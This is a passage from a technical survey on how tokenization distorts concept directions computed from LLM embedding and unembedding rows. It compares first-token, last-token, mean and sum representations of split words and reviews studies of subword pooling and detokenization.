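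A more direct test would average the vector differences between tokens and their translations, then compare the length of this average with the length of a typical difference between words in one script. Neither study reports this test, though it requires only a vocabulary table and a bilingual word list.

### One language in two scripts

Studies comparing hidden states for one language in two scripts have reported apparently conflicting results. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma 3 models 30 sets of Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic. Karne reports that the two versions share no tokens but have similar token counts. He used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features, and measured overlap as the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in either.

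The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Paraphrases within one script had an overlap of 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording. The reverse was true in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, where the overlap was 0.50 across scripts and roughly 0.6 for Serbian paraphrases. Larger models seem to depend less on script. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the overlap was 0.65 across scripts and about 0.5 for paraphrases.

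Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and features in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that respond mainly to one language. They tested Hindi and other languages in their original scripts and after conversion to Latin letters. For most languages, the sets found with the two scripts had an overlap below 0.3. Overlap with English was close to zero, so the models did not simply process the converted text as English.

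The two studies measure different things and use different texts. Karne counts every active feature, including those for a sentence's topic. Verma and colleagues select units that distinguish languages, which leaves out most features that languages share. Serbian speakers regularly use both scripts, whereas automatic conversion of Hindi produces spellings that people rarely type.

Script also cannot explain all of the separation that Verma and colleagues found. They wrote the Hindi text in Latin letters both with and without accent marks, and the two versions activated largely different units. Unfamiliar spellings or different token splits must account for that difference.

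Neither result measures an offset between token rows. A model's layers can connect "voda" and "вода" through the text around them even if their rows are far apart. A language direction estimated from the vocabulary could therefore contain a large script offset even if the model's hidden states are fairly independent of script.

### Byte tokens

When a tokenizer spells a character in bytes, the usual connection between a row and a meaning nearly disappears. The UTF-8 codes of three characters show why:

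```
水  (water)              E6 B0 B4
木  (tree)               E6 9C A8
д   (Cyrillic letter d)  D0 B4
```

The byte E6 begins 4,096 different Chinese characters, including those for "water" and "tree". The byte B4 ends both the Chinese character for "water" and a Cyrillic letter. Each byte token has only one row for all its uses.

The byte E6 is a shared token like "bas", but on a larger scale. The difference between its row and the row for ▁water gives the log-odds of all the characters that the tokenizer begins with E6, taken together, against one English word. This difference reflects the script and general subject of the text far more than the meaning of 水. The first byte only weakly indicates a character's radical, because the 4,096 characters that share it cover many radicals.

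How a byte row is used depends on the tokenizer. If 水 has its own token, the model doesn't need the row for E6, the character's first byte, to write it, and that row is used mostly for rarer characters. Byte-level tokenizers may also have two-byte tokens, which narrow the set of possible characters without necessarily completing one.

Amharic, the most widely spoken language of Ethiopia, is an extreme case. Edman and colleagues counted 7.69 tokens per Amharic word, because the tokenizers split most of its characters into three bytes. The standard Amharic characters all begin with the same byte, E1. If a tokenizer uses single bytes and the spacing matches, any two Amharic words have the same first token, so a male⇒female direction built by subtracting the rows for their first tokens would be exactly zero.

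Models can still work with text in this form. Llama 3.3 scored 96.4% on tasks such as inserting and swapping characters in Amharic, compared with 75.2% in English. Edman and colleagues suspect that it did well because it has learned little Amharic and is less likely to default to real words. A model can thus spell accurately with byte tokens without having learned much about what the words mean.

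Information about a whole character seems to arise mainly after the embedding table. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested ways to replace the pieces of a split character with one vector in Llama 3.2 1B, and compared the model's final hidden states before and after the replacement. With vectors estimated from the pieces' embedding rows, similarity was very high for traditional Chinese but extremely low for Amharic. Results for Amharic were better when the replacement happened in later layers, where the model had already combined the bytes.

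## First-token, last-token and averaged representations

Concept directions are computed by subtracting word vectors, so a researcher who includes a split word has to replace its several rows with one vector. The usual choices are the first token's row, the last token's row, and the mean or sum of all the rows. Each choice adds a different tokenization component to the difference vector, and none keeps the log-odds interpretation in general.

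### Why no choice gives a word's log-odds

Park and colleagues treat each output as a single word, which one hidden state scores in one step. A model writes a split word in several steps. What follows is a derivation. If the word w consists of the tokens w₁ to w_k, the chain rule of probability gives

log P(w | x) = Σ log P(w_j | x, w₁…w_{j−1}) = Σ [λ_j·γ(w_j) − log Z_j].

Here λ₁ is the hidden state after the text x, λ₂ is the hidden state after x and w₁, and so on. Z_j is the sum over the vocabulary that the softmax divides by at step j. Comparing a split word b with a single-token word a then gives the same form as for "princess" and "queen" earlier:

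log [P(b | x) / P(a | x)] = λ₁·(γ(b₁) − γ(a)) + log P(b₂…b_k | x, b₁).

The rows of the later tokens affect only the second term, where the model compares them with later hidden states. A single vector v could replace both terms only if λ₁·v equaled the whole right-hand side in every context. This is impossible in general because λ₁ does not determine the second term. When the model processes b₁, it also uses what it computed at earlier positions, so two texts with the same λ₁ can lead to different continuations.

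A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tokenizer splits "princess" into ▁prin + cess and "principal" into ▁prin + cipal. Suppose also that, after both texts, ▁prin has a probability of 0.4 and ▁queen has a probability of 0.01.

| Text | P(cess) after ▁prin | Log-odds of ▁prin against ▁queen | Log-odds of "princess" against "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king's daughter is a | 0.98 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
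| The head of the school is a | 0.01 | 3.7 | −0.9 |

The first tokens have the same log-odds in both texts, but "princess" is more likely than "queen" in one and less likely in the other.

The sum of the rows resembles the chain rule, which is also a sum over tokens, but λ₁ times the sum of the rows is guaranteed to give the word's total score only if the hidden state stays the same at every step. The hidden state has to change between pieces for a model to write split words reliably. If it didn't, the probabilities would also be the same at every step. Since P(▁prin) and P(cess) cannot add up to more than 1, their product could never exceed 1/4, and the model could never be confident that the next word is "princess".

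Embedding rows have no log-odds interpretation to lose. The effects described below are geometric, so they apply to both tables.

### The first token

The first-token representation of a word is γ(w₁). It is the only one of the four whose difference vector has an exact meaning for the hidden state λ(x), because it gives the combined log-odds of all words that start with this token. As an estimate for one particular word, it leaves out the log-probability of the rest of the word. This term can't be positive, so the first token always makes the split word look at least as likely as it is. The error is 0.02 if the rest of the word has a probability of 98%, but 4.6 if it has a probability of 1%.

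If both words in a pair start with the same token, the difference between their first-token representations is zero. The pair then contributes nothing to the direction, and its projection in a leave-one-out test is also zero, which can make a concept look weaker than it is. If this happens in every pair, there is no direction to estimate.

The chain rule suggests a partial remedy. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "emperor" into ▁em + peror and "empress" into ▁em + press. The terms for ▁em cancel, which leaves

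log [P(empress | x) / P(emperor | x)] = λ(x, ▁em)·(γ(press) − γ(peror)).

This result is as exact as the one for two single tokens, except that it uses the hidden state after ▁em. A researcher could therefore represent such pairs by the first tokens that differ. The resulting direction would mix vectors that apply at the start of a word with ones that apply in the middle.

### The last token

The last-token representation is γ(w_k), which for "princess" is γ(cess). The product λ(x)·γ(cess) is the score for writing "cess" immediately after the text x, without "prin". A model that writes "princess" after x chooses "prin" first, so it does not use λ(x) to choose "cess".

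The last token may also have little to do with the word's meaning. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, give the example of "hitchhiking", which Google's BERT tokenizer splits into "hitch", "hi" and "king". BERT has separate tokens for "king" as a word and "king" as a continuation, but in a byte-pair vocabulary, the token "king" without a leading space can serve as either.

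More often, the last token is a suffix. If a tokenizer splits the past tense of every verb in a list into the verb and "ed", every difference vector contains the row for "ed", so the vectors point in similar directions whatever that row represents. If all rows have the same length and are at right angles to one another, two difference vectors such as γ(ed) − γ(▁pick) and γ(ed) − γ(▁walk) have a cosine of 0.5. In a list of 47 such pairs, each difference has a cosine of 0.70 with the average of the other 46. In a leave-one-out test, this would look like strong evidence for a past-tense direction, although the row for "ed" has no connection to tense in this example.

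A real row for "ed" probably contains information about tense, since the token mostly appears at the end of past-tense verbs. But the test can't separate this information from everything else in the row.

### The mean and the sum

The mean of the rows is (1/k) Σ γ(w_j), and the sum is the same without the division. Both ignore token order. Valois and colleagues found that Gemma 2 splits "admit" into ad + mit and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into mit + ad, so the two words would have the same mean and the same sum. A leading space would make the means and sums differ, because ▁ad and ad have different rows, as do ▁mit and mit. But if every word in a phrase has its own leading space, reordering the words doesn't change the mean or the sum. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "hole black" have the same mean.

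Averaging also shortens vectors. Suppose the average row has been subtracted from every row, and a word has k pieces whose rows are unrelated and have length L. The cross terms in the squared length of their sum are then zero on average, so the sum has a squared length of about kL². Dividing the sum by k gives a mean of length about L/√k, which is 71% of L for two pieces, 58% for three and 50% for four.

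This gives the unsplit word more weight in the difference vector. If that word is a single token with a row of length L, it accounts for two-thirds of the vector's squared length when the split word has two pieces, and four-fifths when it has four. Summing the pieces instead gives the split word more weight, because the sum of k pieces has length √k·L.

The sum has another problem if the mean row μ isn't zero. The sum for a word with k₁ tokens contains k₁ copies of μ, so the difference between a k₁-token word and a k₀-token word contains (k₁ − k₀)μ, which depends only on the number of tokens. This term is also arbitrary, since adding the same vector to every unembedding row changes μ without changing the model's probabilities. Two versions of a model that behave identically could therefore give different directions. The causal inner product doesn't remove the term, because μ is subtracted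 when calculating the covariance but not from the difference vector. Subtracting μ from every row before adding them does remove it, and Valois and colleagues assume this step in their method.

The first token, the last token and the mean don't have this problem, because each contains exactly one copy of μ.

### Regular prefixes and suffixes

The four choices differ most when one word in a pair contains the other. Suppose a tokenizer splits "picked" into ▁pick + ed and "untidy" into ▁un + tidy, while "pick" and "tidy" are single tokens. The difference vectors are then as follows.

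| Representation | pick⇒picked | tidy⇒untidy |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | γ(▁un) − γ(▁tidy) |
| Last token | γ(ed) − γ(▁pick) | γ(tidy) − γ(▁tidy) |
| Mean | ½[γ(ed) − γ(▁pick)] | ½[γ(▁un) + γ(tidy)] − γ(▁tidy) |
| Sum | γ(ed) | γ(▁un) + γ(tidy) − γ(▁tidy) |

For the suffix, the mean gives exactly half of the last-token difference. If every pair in a list has this form, the mean and the last token give the same direction after normalization, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The sum gives the row for "ed" in every pair, so the leave-one-out cosine is 1, even for a list of made-up verbs.

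For the prefix, the last-token difference is between two space variants of the same word, so it reflects only the removal of a leading space and not negation. Since the effect of removing the space is partly the same for all words, the pairs' differences would still agree to some extent, and a researcher could mistake the space direction for a negation direction.

### Space offsets and other components

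The same kind of space offset appears whenever a researcher compares a single spaced token with a split word, because only the first piece of the split word has a leading space. To derive its size, write each row as

γ(t) = μ + s + ε(t),

where s is present only if the token starts with a space and ε(t) is the part specific to the token. In this formula, μ is what all rows have in common apart from the space. Let a be a word that is a single spaced token, and let b be a word with k tokens of which only the first is spaced. The table shows what each choice adds to the difference vector for a⇒b.

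| Representation of b | Space offset | Common part | Length of b's specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0 | L |
| Last token | −s | 0 | L |
| Mean | −((k − 1)/k)s | 0 | L/√k |
| Sum | 0 | (k − 1)μ | √k·L |

The last column again assumes that the specific parts are unrelated and have length L.

The first three rows of the table are all weighted averages whose weights add up to 1. Any such average contains one copy of μ and p copies of s, where p is the weight of the first token, so the difference vector contains −(1 − p)s. This is −(1/2)s for the mean of two tokens and −(3/4)s for the mean of four. Some researchers weight pieces by their number of letters, which makes the space offset depend on where the word is split. For ▁un + tidy, the first piece has weight 2/6, so the difference contains −(2/3)s.

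The offset is large enough to matter, since adding or removing a space moves a token in Llama 3.1's embedding table about 80% as far as replacing it with a random token. It is unclear how much of that shift is the same for all words.

As with other mismatches, the larger the share of affected pairs, the more of the offset stays in the average. Derived, feminine and plural words are usually longer and rarer than their counterparts, so the tokenizer will tend to split words on the same side of each pair, and the offsets will not cancel.

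The shared terms s and μ cancel under all four choices if both words in each pair have the same number of tokens. A researcher with a large word list could therefore pair only words with equal token counts, but this would not correct for suffixes, lost token order, or tokens that the words share with unrelated words.

### A worked example

The following toy calculation estimates a male⇒female direction from three pairs. "King", "queen", "actor" and "actress" are single tokens, but "princess" is split into several tokens. Each row has four coordinates: gender, leading space, other meaning and the part common to all rows. The true direction is (1, 0, 0, 0).

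```
▁king      (−1, 2, 0, 2)
▁queen     ( 1, 2, 0, 2)
▁actor     (−1, 2, 1, 2)
▁actress   ( 1, 2, 1, 2)
▁prince    (−1, 2, 0, 2)
▁prin      ( 0, 2, 1, 2)
cess       ( 1, 0, 2, 2)
```

Both single-token pairs differ by (2, 0, 0, 0), which points exactly in the true direction. "Princess" is (0, 2, 1, 2) using the first token, (1, 0, 2, 2) using the last token, (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) as a mean and (1, 2, 3, 4) as a sum. Subtracting "prince" from each and adding the other two differences gives these results.

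| Representation | princess − prince | Total of three pairs | Cosine with true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 11° |
| Last token | (2, −2, 2, 0) | (6, −2, 2, 0) | 0.90 | 25° |
| Mean | (1.5, −1, 1.5, 0) | (5.5, −1, 1.5, 0) | 0.95 | 18° |
| Sum | (2, 0, 3, 2) | (6, 0, 3, 2) | 0.86 | 31° |

The −2 in the last-token row is the full space offset, and the −1 in the mean is half of it. The final 2 in the sum is the extra copy of the common part. Subtracting the common part from all rows first would raise the cosine for the sum to 0.89.

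The first token does best here only because "prince" is male. The row for ▁prin has no gender, so subtracting the row for "prince" from it gives a difference that points toward female.

The ranking also depends on the values in the vectors. If the third coordinate of ▁prin were 4 instead of 1, because of its use in words such as "principal", the last token would be the best choice, with a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the mean, 0.78 for the first token and 0.69 for the sum.

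Two perfect pairs also hide much of the error from the prince–princess pair, which alone gives cosines of 0.71, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.49 with the original numbers. Leaving that pair out gives a cosine of exactly 1, but only because the toy single-token pairs contain no noise. In a real list with few pairs, adding an imperfect pair might reduce the noise by more than the error it introduces.

### Studies of subword pooling

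Researchers have compared these choices for more than five years under the name subword pooling. Most pool hidden states, which the model computes from the whole word and often the surrounding sentence. Their rankings may not carry over to vocabulary rows, because a row is the same wherever its token appears.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) made the most detailed comparison in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*. They tested nine pooling methods on two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. For each method, they trained small classifiers to predict a word's grammatical features, its part of speech or whether it belongs to a name. The table shows some of their results for mBERT's sixth layer, in percent.

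| Task | First | Last | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| English named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The last token was better than the first in every grammatical task except Arabic case. Finnish shows why, since it marks case with endings, such as "ssa" in "talossa" (in the house), and mBERT splits 67% of Finnish words, compared with 14% of English ones. When Ács and colleagues trained a small network to weight the tokens, the last token got the highest weight for more than 80% of words. They had no data for languages that rely heavily on prefixes, where the first token might do better.

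For names, the choice of representation made little difference. Whether a word belongs to a name depends largely on the surrounding sentence, and the hidden state at every piece of the word contains information about that sentence.

Results from lower layers are more relevant to vocabulary rows because the hidden states there contain less context, and the accuracy gap between the first and last token was larger in these layers. For Finnish case, the last token was up to eight times as accurate as the first. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the first token must have been right at most 12.5% of the time, not far above chance for 12 cases.

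These results support using the last token for concept directions, but they also give a reason for caution. The last token does well in these tasks because it contains the word's ending, which a classifier that predicts case should use. A researcher who wants a direction for meaning would have to show that it captures more than the ending. The near-tie between the mean and the sum also doesn't transfer to concept directions, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore a component that depends on the number of tokens, but subtraction keeps it.

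*Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) averaged the pieces of each word in all its experiments, so it did not compare the mean with the first or last token. The experiments used BERT models for six languages and varied the layers, the amount of context and whether the average included BERT's special markers. One test used vector subtraction on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, the source of most of Park and colleagues' word pairs, and BERT's averaged vectors were competitive with those from the older model fastText.

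That result depended on which of the model's layers were used. In many of the tests, the embedding layer alone gave worse vectors than an average over several lower layers. In tests of word similarity without context, an average over the six lower layers scored 0.561, compared with 0.218 for the six upper layers.

Including the special markers in the average made the vectors worse. The same mistake is easy to make with vocabulary rows, because LLaMA-2's tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker to every string. If a researcher includes the marker's row, m, in the average, it has a weight of 1/2 in the vector for a single-token word and 1/3 in the vector for a two-token word. Subtracting the single-token vector from the two-token vector then leaves a term of −m/6, which is the same for every such pair.

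For words split into pieces, Garí Soler and colleagues compared a plain average of the pieces' hidden states, an average weighted by piece length, and the longest piece alone. They did not test the last piece because Bommasani and colleagues had already found that averaging worked better. They scored each method by how well the cosines between word representations correlated with the words' similarity in WordNet, an English dictionary database organized by meaning. The plain average did best overall. For nouns with a single meaning, when both words were split, BERT's correlation was 0.43 for the plain average, 0.40 for the weighted average and 0.26 for the longest piece.

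They also found that pairs with one split word usually did worse than pairs with two, which resembles the mismatch between "prince" and "princess". They suggest two reasons. The first is that these pairs compare an averaged vector with an ordinary one. The longest-piece method supports this, since it doesn't average and accounts for nearly all the exceptions. The second is that a split word and a whole word usually differ more in frequency than two split words do. When they balanced the frequencies, pairs with one split word mostly did better than pairs with two, so frequency probably explains more of the gap.

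Pairs of split words also had higher cosines on average than pairs of whole words, even though the two groups of pairs were equally similar in meaning. Garí Soler and colleagues suggest that word pieces have similar vectors because they occur in similar positions. Word pieces would then share a component, like the space offset. But the same pattern appeared in CharacterBERT, a model that builds each word's vector from its characters and never splits words. Splitting therefore can't be the only cause, and rare words may have similar vectors even when they aren't split.

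*Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) argues that a plain average gives uninformative pieces too much weight, and tests weights that are either based on how rare a piece is or learned during training. Learning the weights requires a training task, which a researcher subtracting vocabulary rows doesn't have.

Work on newer models often uses a word's last token to represent the whole word. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the last token is the first that can reflect the whole word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the last token because earlier studies located the meaning of the whole word there. This reasoning applies only to hidden states. The vocabulary row for "cess" is the same in "princess" and "recess", so it does not contain the meaning of either word.

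### Tests closer to vocabulary rows

Two studies test this more directly by splitting words that have their own token, so each word's own vector can serve as the correct answer.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 English words that are single tokens in six models and can also be split into two shorter tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They processed the word and its two pieces separately. At every layer, including the embedding layer, they combined the pieces' vectors and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector belonged to the original word.

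In all six models, adding the two vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference. The result also applies to the mean, because the mean of two vectors is half their sum and the test ignores vector length. Accuracy was high for Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, but only moderate for Llama 3 and 3.1, where it dropped almost immediately after the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher for words with meaningful internal structure, such as "prepared", than for root words such as "dog" or "progress". This suggests that averaging may work better when a word is split at a suffix than when it is split into pieces like "prin" and "cess".

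Peng and colleagues first fitted a rotation from the summed vectors to the whole-word vectors using 2,745 of the words, then tested it on the other 687. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a good result shows that the summed vectors are arranged among themselves in roughly the same way as the whole-word vectors. It doesn't show that the sum of "li" and "mit" is close to the vector for "limit" without the rotation. Subtracting one summed vector from another may therefore be reasonable, but subtracting the whole-word vector for "prince" from the sum of "prin" and "cess" may mix two coordinate systems. The published results don't show how much worse the match is without the rotation.

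In a test without a fitted rotation, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each into two pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They computed the vectors with J-lens, which transforms each unembedding row to estimate how a hidden state in an earlier layer affects that token's later score. Because the transformation is linear, averaging vectors before or after it gives the same result, although the transformation can change the cosines between vectors. For each word, they checked whether the first piece's vector was closer to the word's own vector than to those of the other 499 words, and did the same for the mean of the two pieces' vectors.

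| Model | First piece: correct | Mean: correct | First piece: cosine with wrong words | Mean: cosine with wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 66.0% | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.0% | 23.4% | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2% | 66.8% | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.089 |

Random vectors were right at most 0.4% of the time, so the pieces contain a lot of information about the word. The mean was better than the first piece in four models and worse in Gemma-3. Gong and colleagues did not test the last piece or the sum, but for words split into two pieces the sum would give the same result as the mean.

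The last two columns fit the derivation above. Averaging shrinks what is specific to each piece and keeps what all vectors share, so the mean should be more similar to unrelated words than the first piece is. It was in all five models, but only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the derivation predicts a cosine of about 0.09 if the pieces are unrelated, but the measured value was 0.070. This may be partly because the reference words have a leading space and the second piece normally doesn't.

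These percentages probably overstate how well the pieces would work in a concept direction. To pass the test, a vector only has to be closer to the right word than to 499 others, most of which are nearly at right angles to it. A vector for "princess" could pass and still have the wrong gender component. The words were also common enough to be single tokens in all five models, and pieces like "air" and "port" are more closely related to the meaning of the whole word than many pieces of rarer words are.

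Even under these favorable conditions, the first piece and the mean each failed for 33% to 77% of the words, depending on the model. When Gong and colleagues instead ran the two pieces through the model and built a vector from its hidden states, the right word came first 98.0% to 99.8% of the time.

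## Representing the whole word: token matrices and hidden states

The first token, the last token and the average each discard part of a split word. A researcher can keep more of the word by storing all of its unembedding rows, in order, as a matrix, or by running the word through the model and using a hidden state computed from all the pieces. The matrix still consists of vocabulary vectors. The hidden state usually identifies the word much better, but it also depends on things other than the word.

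### A word as an ordered matrix

Valois and colleagues propose the matrix approach under the name Frame Representation Hypothesis. They want a method that covers the whole dictionary, of which fewer than 1% of lemmas are single tokens in most models. A frame is an ordered set of linearly independent vectors, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The hypothesis treats a word as the frame made of its tokens' unembedding rows, and a concept as the average of the frames of words that share it. If a tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", the word's matrix has two columns:

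F = [γ(prin), γ(cess)]

Unlike an average of the rows, the matrix preserves their order, so "admit" and "mitad" are different.

The concept matrix C is the one closest to the words' matrices in total squared distance, among matrices whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. To find it, add up the words' matrices to get M, filling in missing columns with zeros. Singular value decomposition then writes M as U S Vᵀ, where S contains all the stretching. Leaving out S gives

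C = U Vᵀ.

If every word is a single token, C is simply the sum of their rows, scaled to length 1.

This is an average of words, not of differences between paired words, so anything that all the words share stays in it, including a leading space. A researcher who wants a male⇒female direction would have to subtract a matrix for male words from one for female words. As a derivation, consider "prince" as one token and "princess" as two. Subtracting column by column gives

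[γ(▁prin) − γ(▁prince), γ(cess)].

Both tokens in the first column have a leading space, so the shared space offset cancels. It does not cancel when using the last token or the mean. The second column involves only one token, so nothing cancels and the column contains the whole row for "cess", including whatever that row shares with every other row.

### Scores that depend on the number of tokens

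To compare two words, or a word and a concept, the method uses the cosine between their matrices. If A has k columns, B has m columns and every column has length 1, the correlation is

corr(A, B) = (1/√(km)) Σ aⱼ·bⱼ,

where the sum runs over the positions that both matrices have, from 1 to the smaller of k and m.

A difference in token count limits this score. For a one-token word and a three-token word, the sum has a single term, a₁·b₁, which is at most 1, so the correlation is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, however similar the words are in meaning. Two three-token words can reach 1. In general, the limit is the square root of the ratio of the smaller token count to the larger, which is 0.71 for one token against two and 0.82 for two against three. Ranking a dictionary by correlation with a three-column concept matrix therefore favors three-token words.

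Dividing each score by its limit would remove this bias, but different words could then get a perfect score. For example, "king" and "kingfisher" would get a perfect score if a tokenizer split "kingfisher" into three tokens starting with ▁king.

Comparing tokens by position also causes trouble with prefixes. Suppose "tidy" is the single token ▁tidy, "untidy" is ▁un + tidy, "uneven" is ▁un + even, and the rows for different tokens are all at right angles. "Untidy" and "uneven" have a correlation of 0.5 because they share their first column. "Tidy" and "untidy" have a correlation of 0 because the formula compares ▁tidy with ▁un and ignores the second column of "untidy". In a real model, the rows for ▁tidy and tidy would be similar, but the formula never compares them.

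### Testing the evidence for the hypothesis

Valois and colleagues' main empirical finding is that over 99% of words in several languages have linearly independent token vectors. This result is almost guaranteed, because a few generic vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost never linearly dependent. Two vectors, for example, are dependent only if one is an exact multiple of the other, so in LLaMA-2 all 4,096 pairs of entries would need to have the same ratio. A meaningless string of different tokens is just as likely to have independent vectors as a real word.

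The exceptions are also predictable. A word that uses the same token twice always fails because its matrix has two identical columns. For example, a tokenizer that splits Amharic into single bytes would repeat the byte E1 in every word of two or more characters. These failures depend on the tokenizer, so they aren't evidence about how the model represents meaning.

Valois and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect independence, arguing that if two tokens had collinear rows, one would always score higher than the other when the model chooses the next token. This is incorrect because the order depends on the sign of the hidden state's dot product with the rows, which changes with the text. Suppose that token b's row is 1.5 times token a's row. If the hidden state's dot product with a's row is 2, a scores 2 and b scores 3, so b is higher. If the dot product is −2, the scores are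 −2 and −3, so a is higher. Adding the same vector to every row would also generally make the two rows non-collinear without changing any probability, so collinearity cannot determine which token scores higher.

A third piece of evidence comes from comparing words with concept matrices built from those same words. The overlap inflates the correlations, which a leave-one-out test would have avoided.

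Valois and colleagues also used concept matrices to steer text generation in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi 3 and Qwen2-VL models, and to expose gender and language biases. This suggests that the matrices contain usable information about concepts. But steering can work with any vectors that have some connection to the concept, so its success does not show that words are best represented as matrices.

A token matrix also has the problem of shared tokens, because its columns for "princess" are the same vectors that represent "prin" and "cess" in other words.

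### Token erasure

The model does combine the pieces when it reads a word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at the current position and its neighbors. They then tested the Llama-2 probes on the last tokens of about 80,000 split words from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the probes could easily identify the current and previous tokens at most positions, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a split word.

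This suggests that the model overwrites the identity of the pieces as it forms a representation of the word. LLaMA-2 splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, none of which means "north" or "east", so the pieces are of little use once the model has represented the whole word. A hidden state with less information about its tokens should add a smaller tokenization component to a concept direction. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

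Erasure does not reliably identify the words a model has assembled. Feucht and colleagues used a score based on erasure to extract likely vocabulary items from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the extracted sequences were split words or names, but these covered less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the extracted sequences were split words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists", which may also be units for that model.

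### How often a model recovers the word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured how often the last token's hidden state identifies the whole word. They artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the embedding row that best matched the hidden state belonged to the original word. They repeated the test with typos, which also make the tokenizer split a word.

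Words that a tokenizer normally splits have no row of their own to compare with. For these, the researchers put the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the right word. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Words | Best layers | Correct there | Correct in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, artificially split | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
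| Single-token words with typos | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer splits | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row is the most relevant for concept directions. For 22.6% of these words, no layer gave a hidden state from which the model could repeat the word. Some of them may still have a useful representation, because the test requires the model to interpret a vector it has never received as input. A correct repetition shows that the hidden state identifies the word, but the state may still not contain the right meaning.

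The choice of layer also matters, since accuracy falls after the peak. This may be because the hidden state begins to represent the prediction for the next token instead of the current word. A researcher who uses the final layer could therefore miss a word that was easy to recover from an earlier layer.

### How the pieces come together

In each model layer, attention copies information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last token of a split word attends strongly to the preceding piece in the first two or three layers and much less in later layers. They then tested the feed-forward networks on words such as "eating", artificially split into "eat" and "ing". When they removed the network outputs that matched the whole word, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same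 number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect.

Part of this process can be found in the model's weights, without running it on any text. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) separates the first-layer attention of GPT-2 into effects of the tokens and effects of their positions. For the token "iens", one attention head gives its two highest scores among all 50,257 tokens to ▁sap and Al, which form "sapiens" and "aliens". The position effects favor nearby tokens. Together, the two effects direct attention to the pieces most likely to belong to the same word.

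Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the main steps in Llama-2-7B more precisely. They ran single-token words through the model whole and split in two, then measured the cosine between the two hidden states near the end of the model. Some splits worked much better than others:

| Word | Split | Cosine with the unsplit word |
|---|---|---|
| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |
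| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |

Comparing words that share a token can separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward network within a layer. "Poor" and "error" end with the same token, so only attention can bring in the difference between them. The researchers replaced the attention output in the second layer of the "error" run with the one from the "poor" run. Over about 6,400 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful representation of the other word. For pairs like "folder" and "food", which start with the same token, the same replacement closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

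The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, including the Llama family, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. Longer words also needed more layers. In Llama-2-7B, six-token words needed four more than two-token words.

Busigin and Pinter dispute one part of Kaplan and colleagues' account, the claim that the feed-forward networks retrieve words from an internal lexicon. When they gradually scaled the second layer's feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the cosine rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the network does not perform a discrete lookup. But they scaled the output after the network had produced it, so a vector retrieved by lookup could produce the same smooth curve.

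### When assembly fails

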